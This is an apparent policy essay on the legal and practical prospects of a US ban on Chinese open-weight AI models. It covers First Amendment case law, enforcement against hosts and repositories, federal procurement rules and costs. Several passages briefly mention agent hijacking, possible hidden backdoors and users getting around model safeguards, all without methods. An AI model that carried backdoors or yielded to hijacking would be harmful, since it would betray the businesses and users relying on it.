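Moonshot and DeepSeek could not bring this case from China. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. That case concerned American funding to fight HIV and AIDS overseas. Congress required recipients to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and the Court allowed it to impose that condition on foreign groups, even those affiliated with American ones.

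The plaintiffs would instead be Americans whose activities the ban restricted. Hugging Face could sue over its right to distribute model weights, a researcher over the right to obtain and republish them, and a US company that hosts the models over its business of providing their answers to customers.

Their best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 law required the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that officials considered "communist political propaganda" and deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. The Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American writer and publisher. The Supreme Court struck down the law because it burdened Lamont's own First Amendment rights, regardless of whether the magazine's publishers had any. Blocking a download altogether would burden the recipient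 more than requiring him to return a card.

*Lamont* does not give Americans a right to import everything that contains information. In *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs* (1968), the Second Circuit upheld sanctions rules that required a licence to import publications from China and North Vietnam. The court accepted that the government aimed to keep dollars from hostile countries and that the effect on readers was incidental. Congress later limited such restrictions through IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, but the court's constitutional reasoning could still help the government against a US host that pays Moonshot. It would not help against someone who downloads K3 for free, because no money goes to China.

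*Lamont* also concerned a magazine, which is plainly speech. A court that saw weights as a machine part would have little reason to apply that decision.

### What the TikTok ruling leaves open

The government's strongest recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld PAFACA, the law that required TikTok's sale. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech. They applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress had a reason unrelated to what people posted, which was that China could use its control over TikTok's owner to obtain sensitive data about 170 million American users and their contacts. The government had also warned that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

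That reasoning would support restrictions on Moonshot's own app, but it does not apply to a copy of K3 on an American server, because that copy sends Moonshot no data. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at another speaker would require a separate inquiry.

The government could still benefit from the Supreme Court's willingness to trust official predictions about national security. Wang and Lee argue that this deference, which they trace to earlier disputes over Huawei's telecommunications equipment, means the government needs less evidence. They warn against extending it much further. *Junger* is stricter, quoting the Court's requirement that harms be "real, not merely conjectural" and that a rule reduce them "in a direct and material way".

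The government would still have several security interests when a model runs locally. The best documented concern, at least for DeepSeek's models, is susceptibility to hijacking. That danger is greatest when a company gives an agent access to sensitive data or systems, so a rule about such deployments would address it without restricting research copies. The government could also cite hidden backdoors, which could cause severe harm. But nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer deliberately planted one, so this justification would rely heavily on courts deferring to the government.

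Hacking ability is another serious concern, but users can also get around the safeguards on American open-weight models, so the plaintiffs would ask why the ban covers only Chinese ones. That inconsistency would not necessarily defeat the law, because the Court in the TikTok case allowed Congress to address one part of a problem at a time. Still, a rule covering any open-weight model above a tested level of hacking ability would be easier to defend than one based on nationality.

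Political slant is the legally riskiest reason the government could give for a ban, though officials may find CAISI's finding about Communist Party narratives persuasive. A law that restricts material because of the views it expresses normally faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A warning label would be an obvious alternative to a ban. *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, from the advocacy group TechFreedom, argues that most current proposals to limit what AI systems produce would fail strict scrutiny.

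The Supreme Court's decision on talk therapy also suggests that one-sided rules are legally risky. Colorado had barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support clients in exploring their identity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Supreme Court Round-Up* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the justices reversed a ruling in the state's favour. A law that banned models that favour Beijing's account of history, but not those that favour other accounts, would invite a similar challenge.

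If the government objects to a model's slant, adding a security reason may not solve the First Amendment problem. In the TikTok case, data collection was enough to justify the law without the concern about manipulation. For a model that runs locally, the government would need another neutral reason that could justify the whole ban on its own.

### Downloading, distribution and hosting

A ban on downloading would be the hardest restriction to defend. It would cover a researcher who wants to examine K3 on an isolated computer and who sends neither data nor money to China. Under the Third Circuit's test, the researcher would have to explain in detail how obtaining or sharing the weights communicates ideas. If a court accepted that explanation, the ban would restrict far more speech than is needed to address the hijacking risk. Someone who only wants a cheap coding assistant would have a much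 weaker claim.

A ban on distribution through repositories has a better chance because *Corley* upheld limits on both posting and linking. But the program in *Corley* had one main function, and Congress had targeted it. K3 can write wedding speeches as well as software for cyberattacks, so a ban on the whole model would prevent much more lawful activity than the limits in *Corley* did.

Whether a ban survives a First Amendment challenge could depend on what it covers. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that AI openness is not all or nothing and that the law should address a model's components more precisely. A ban limited to weights would be easier to defend than one that also removed technical papers and readable source code, which have much stronger claims to protection. Restricting derivatives would also be difficult, because an American who modifies Qwen and publishes the result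 has First Amendment rights of her own. The government would have to justify barring her from publishing on the ground that her model is based on a Chinese one.

A ban on commercial hosting would be the most likely of the three to survive. A host keeps the weights on its own machines and sells the use of them, so it does not share code as Bernstein and Junger wanted to. Researchers could still download the files, and customers could get answers from other models. If the government documented a security risk in the models it covered, a court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably uphold the ban, even if mandatory testing might have worked nearly as well. The ban would be much harder to defend if the government justified it by the political content of the models' output, because a host's customers receive mostly text.

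## Where a ban could be enforced and what it would cost

A ban on commercial hosting is the restriction most likely to survive in court, and it is also the easiest to enforce for the largest Chinese models. Running a large model such as K3 takes equipment that few people own, so most Americans who use it will depend on a company that the government can identify and fine. A small model can run on a laptop without anyone but the owner knowing. Many Chinese weights also reach Americans inside products with American names, and the government would have to establish where those models came from before it could enforce the ban.

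### Repositories and private copies

Hugging Face is an American company, so the government could enforce an order against it. It would comply by deleting Moonshot's K3 page or blocking visitors with American internet addresses. A VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, would get around the block. Deletion would remove the most convenient source, but Alibaba runs a similar repository, ModelScope, in China, where a US order has no force. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that open weights also circulate as torrents, in which users send pieces of a file directly to each other, with no central server to shut down.

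Hugging Face would also have to look for copies that other users had uploaded. It could find identical ones automatically by comparing hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. But changing a single weight or compressing the model produces a different hash. If an order covered every modified version, the company would have to judge which models on its site descend from a Chinese one.

Private copies would be harder to control. Congress could try to make it illegal to keep K3, but the government would have to learn who had it. Hugging Face's records might identify some of the people who downloaded it, but not those who got it from a torrent or a colleague. Tom's Hardware notes that regulators have little means of seeing which model a company runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Enforcement would depend on audits and informants. Someone planning a cyberattack would keep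 their copy, even though university researchers and corporate legal departments would probably delete theirs.

### Why the largest models need a host

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, or half a byte, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. The published download is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, probably because Moonshot stores some of the weights more precisely. A business with a one-gigabit connection, which moves 125 megabytes a second, can download it in about three and a half hours.

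Running K3 is much harder. For reasonable speed, the weights have to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each hold about 1.54 terabytes, which leaves little or no room beyond the weights for the working memory each conversation needs. K3 therefore requires more than one standard eight-chip server, or a server whose chips have more memory. Either option costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

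A model with 8 billion weights, also at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 gigabytes. It downloads in roughly half a minute on the same connection and runs on an ordinary laptop. DeepSeek's R1 release included a Llama-based model of this size.

An order to US hosts would therefore cut most Americans off from K3 but barely affect access to the small model. It would also be easy to police, because hosts list their models in public catalogues and an inspector could check compliance by opening an account.

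Some use of K3 would continue. An American business could buy access from a European host, unless the order also covered foreign services. It could also rent accelerators from a cloud provider and load the weights itself, and the provider may not know what the customer runs. Tom's Hardware suggests that companies might also host a banned model through subsidiaries, though cloud providers' customer identity checks would make this harder.

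Large companies could avoid a hosting ban by buying servers and running the model themselves. They are best placed to do this because self-hosting makes most economic sense for heavy, steady use, but they also have the most to lose if the government catches them breaking a wider ban. A startup that needs K3 for a few hours a day would have to find another model.

The size at which a model needs a host can change. Engineers can store a model in fewer bits per weight, with some loss of quality, and people can run large models slowly from ordinary computer memory. If small models keep improving, more of the abilities that worry officials will be available on machines that no host controls.

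### Chinese weights in American products

The coding company Cursor built one of its products on a Moonshot model. Cursor knows which weights it started from, so the government could order it to stop using them or to disclose their origin. Its customers can't easily check this themselves. Another software vendor that built on Cursor's product might not know the origin either, and an order against "Moonshot models" would give that vendor no obvious reason to ask.

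The copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used to analyse its July 2026 break-in is a harder case because Nvidia released it. Nvidia publishes compressed versions of other developers' models so that they run efficiently on its chips. Compression normally changes a model's behaviour very little, so there would be good reason for a rule about backdoors or hijacking to cover Nvidia's version. There would be much less reason for a rule about Chinese control to cover it, because an American company released the file and another ran it on its own machines.

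An essay published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites the episode as evidence that AI risks do not divide neatly between American and Chinese models. It also raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model improved by a US startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A ban would need a test for when a model stops being Chinese, and further training makes that hard to determine.

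Investigators can best detect whether one model was built from another when they have the weights of both. Light further training changes most weights only slightly, so the derivative still closely resembles the original. Heavy retraining or merging several models weakens the resemblance. When the product is a hosted service, investigators see only its answers, which are much poorer evidence. A chatbot may call itself by another model's name just because its training data included that model's output.

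Comparing weights can also attribute a model to the wrong country. DeepSeek's small Llama-based model shares the politically triggered coding flaws that CrowdStrike found in R1, but its weights would match Meta's. Unlike a rule based on inherited weights, a rule based on who trained the model would cover it.

### How federal rules draw the line

Federal purchasing is the only area where the government has already had to write such definitions. It is also the least disputed form of restriction. Even the Atlantic Council essay, which opposes a ban, accepts that the government has wide freedom to choose which AI products it buys.

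Congress began with one developer, DeepSeek. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, bars the Defense Department from using "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek develops. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, as reproduced in the legislation database AGORA, also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from companies in which High Flyer owns at least 20%. Contractors may not use this AI on defence contracts, but they can use it in their other work. The defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research, security testing and critical missions.

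The act does not define "successor". The word most naturally means DeepSeek's own next model, since "developed by" applies to successors too. On that reading, a model that a Californian company made from R1 would fall outside the ban. Moonshot and Z.ai come under a separate provision, which required the secretary to consider excluding AI from any company based in a "covered nation" or on certain government lists. Contractors have to comply with that provision only if the secretary acts on it.

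The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027, which the committee sent to the full Senate on 15 June, contains a section 1651 on "improvements" to the same prohibition (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The next section concerns an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". A software bill of materials lists a program's components. If suppliers had to include the base model in theirs, the department would not need to detect the model's origin from the weights.

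The order against DeepSeek dated 24 July 2026 goes further. The Department of Homeland Security issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), a 2018 law that lets the government exclude a supplier from federal purchasing and systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order covers DeepSeek's products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase clearly covers a chatbot that runs R1 on American servers, and probably covers a model that an American company trained on R1's answers. Read literally, it could even cover an accounting program whose author used DeepSeek to write part of the code.

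Most of the risks the department cites apply to the hosted service: its servers are in China, it collects personal details, and Chinese authorities might obtain users' prompts. Only the warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" applies to a local copy. The order encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic until they have removed everything. Monitoring would reveal a connection to DeepSeek's servers, but not a derivative model running inside an agency.

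Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice of 20 October. The order exempts national security systems. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that it also does not cover private computers or personal use, and expects tracking third-party products to be a major problem.

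Contractors will have to do much of that tracking. The National Law Review describes an interim rule that requires federal contracts issued after 4 December 2023 to include clauses that keep excluded products out of the supply chain. The government has had little practice with these clauses because it issued its first FASCSA order, against the Swiss software company Acronis, only in September 2025.

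The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, has tried to write a rule for foreign AI generally. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have prohibited foreign AI systems in work on its contracts. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* warned that the ban would cover foreign open-source components. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the June draft replaced the ban with criteria such as American incorporation and protection from foreign compulsion, and made some allowance for incidental foreign components. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still objected that the rule might exclude open-source AI.

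The final clause took effect on 19 October. It distinguishes open-weight models, whose training code and data remain private, from "fully open" models, whose developers publish them too. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-origin terms down to subcontractors for fully open models or certain open-source components. K3 does not appear to qualify for either exception, because Moonshot published the weights without the training data.

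Contractors comply with the GSA clause through paperwork. They collect statements from subcontractors, document their checks and report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems, so a company could sell the government an ordinary product while its staff used Qwen.

### Who would pay for a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that it would raise costs for American businesses and leave them with fewer suppliers. On 22 July 2026, the startup investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies wrote to the administration that losing foreign models would be "a tax on intelligence" that competitors abroad would not pay. They cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products, though the figure does not separate Chinese models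 from American ones.

Chinese models can be much cheaper than American ones. Tom's Hardware compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at $0.87 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at $50. A company that generated a billion output tokens a month would pay $870 for DeepSeek's model and $50,000 for Anthropic's. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says the cryptocurrency exchange uses GLM-5.2 and Kimi in its live products and has cut its AI spending nearly in half while using more tokens.

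Those figures overstate what a ban would cost most users. Few companies that chose DeepSeek for its price would replace it with one of the most expensive American models. The $0.87 is also what DeepSeek itself charges, and a business that wants its data to stay in the United States has to pay an American host or run its own servers. Price per token is an imperfect measure of cost because a weaker model may need more tokens to finish a task, and CAISI's 2025 tests found DeepSeek's models less cost-efficient than American ones.

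How much a ban would hurt users depends on how much worse or more expensive the best permitted substitute is than the Chinese model. Nvidia, Google, the Allen Institute for AI and France's Mistral publish open weights. However, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, so a ban then would have pushed some users to a weaker model or a more expensive closed one.

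David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, sees a threat to competition. In a post that Tom's Hardware quotes, he called the top closed labs "already a duopoly" by revenue and accused them of wanting Washington to remove their open-source competitors. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell argued more gently in a 24 July letter that open weights stop AI's gains from concentrating in a few hands. All three sell chips, servers or cloud services to people who run open-weight models.

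Supporters of restrictions also make an argument about competition. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author also wrote a report on Chinese models for the Center for a New American Security, contends that these models are displacing America's open-source developers. This is plausible, since it is hard to sell an open model when a rival gives away a better one. A restriction could help those developers but hurt the startups that now use Chinese weights, and the startups would recover only if the American models caught up.

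The same author thinks a rushed ban would fail. He would have CAISI test Chinese models first, then restrict hosting based on the results. The whole testing operation would cost about $60 million a year. He would go beyond government systems because code written by a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. That is a fair objection to relying on purchasing rules alone, although testing the code before the contractor uses it would address the same danger.

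Anthropic opposes a "blanket ban on open-weights models", according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The company wants measures to stop firms based in authoritarian states from distilling American models, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* endorses the safety tests but calls the distillation measures an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open-source competitors. Anthropic would gain commercially if Chinese models left the market, but safety tests that applied equally to its own models would be harder to dismiss as protectionism.

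The best-supported position on the House's China committee is to restrict government use. In June 2025, its chair, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced a bill to create a list of adversary AI that federal agencies could not buy or use without an exemption. Moolenaar said "hostile AI systems have no business operating inside our government", PYMNTS reported. The bill would not directly cost private users anything. A supplier could get a product removed from the list by providing credible evidence that no foreign adversary controls or influences it.

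### Would deterring large companies be enough?

Nobody can recall a downloaded file, but officials who favour restrictions may not need to. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, describes a strategy of using purchasing rules, the threat of Entity List designations and public pressure to get American companies to drop Chinese models themselves. Large companies have auditors, insurers and government customers, so they may decide that a cheaper model isn't worth the trouble.

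The record so far suggests that threats alone are weak. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet the head of Coinbase, a publicly traded financial company, openly credits Z.ai's model with saving money. A binding order with fines would change companies' behavior much faster, but it would have to survive the legal challenges that informal pressure avoids.

Whether deterrence is enough depends on the harm. The risk from agent hijacking would fall if companies that give AI agents access to customer records or payment systems switched to a more resistant model. Deterrence would do little about hackers, because they have no auditors to satisfy and those who need K3 can rent accelerators abroad.

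A ban would affect Chinese developers differently. Moonshot would lose licence fees if large American hosts dropped K3. If Airbnb dropped Qwen, Alibaba would lose a prominent user but no income, because Airbnb pays it nothing.

Pressure on companies that admit to using Chinese models gives others a reason to hide their use. Requiring companies to disclose the base model, with penalties for false statements, would make hiding it riskier. The requirement would still miss vendors who don't know which models their suppliers used.
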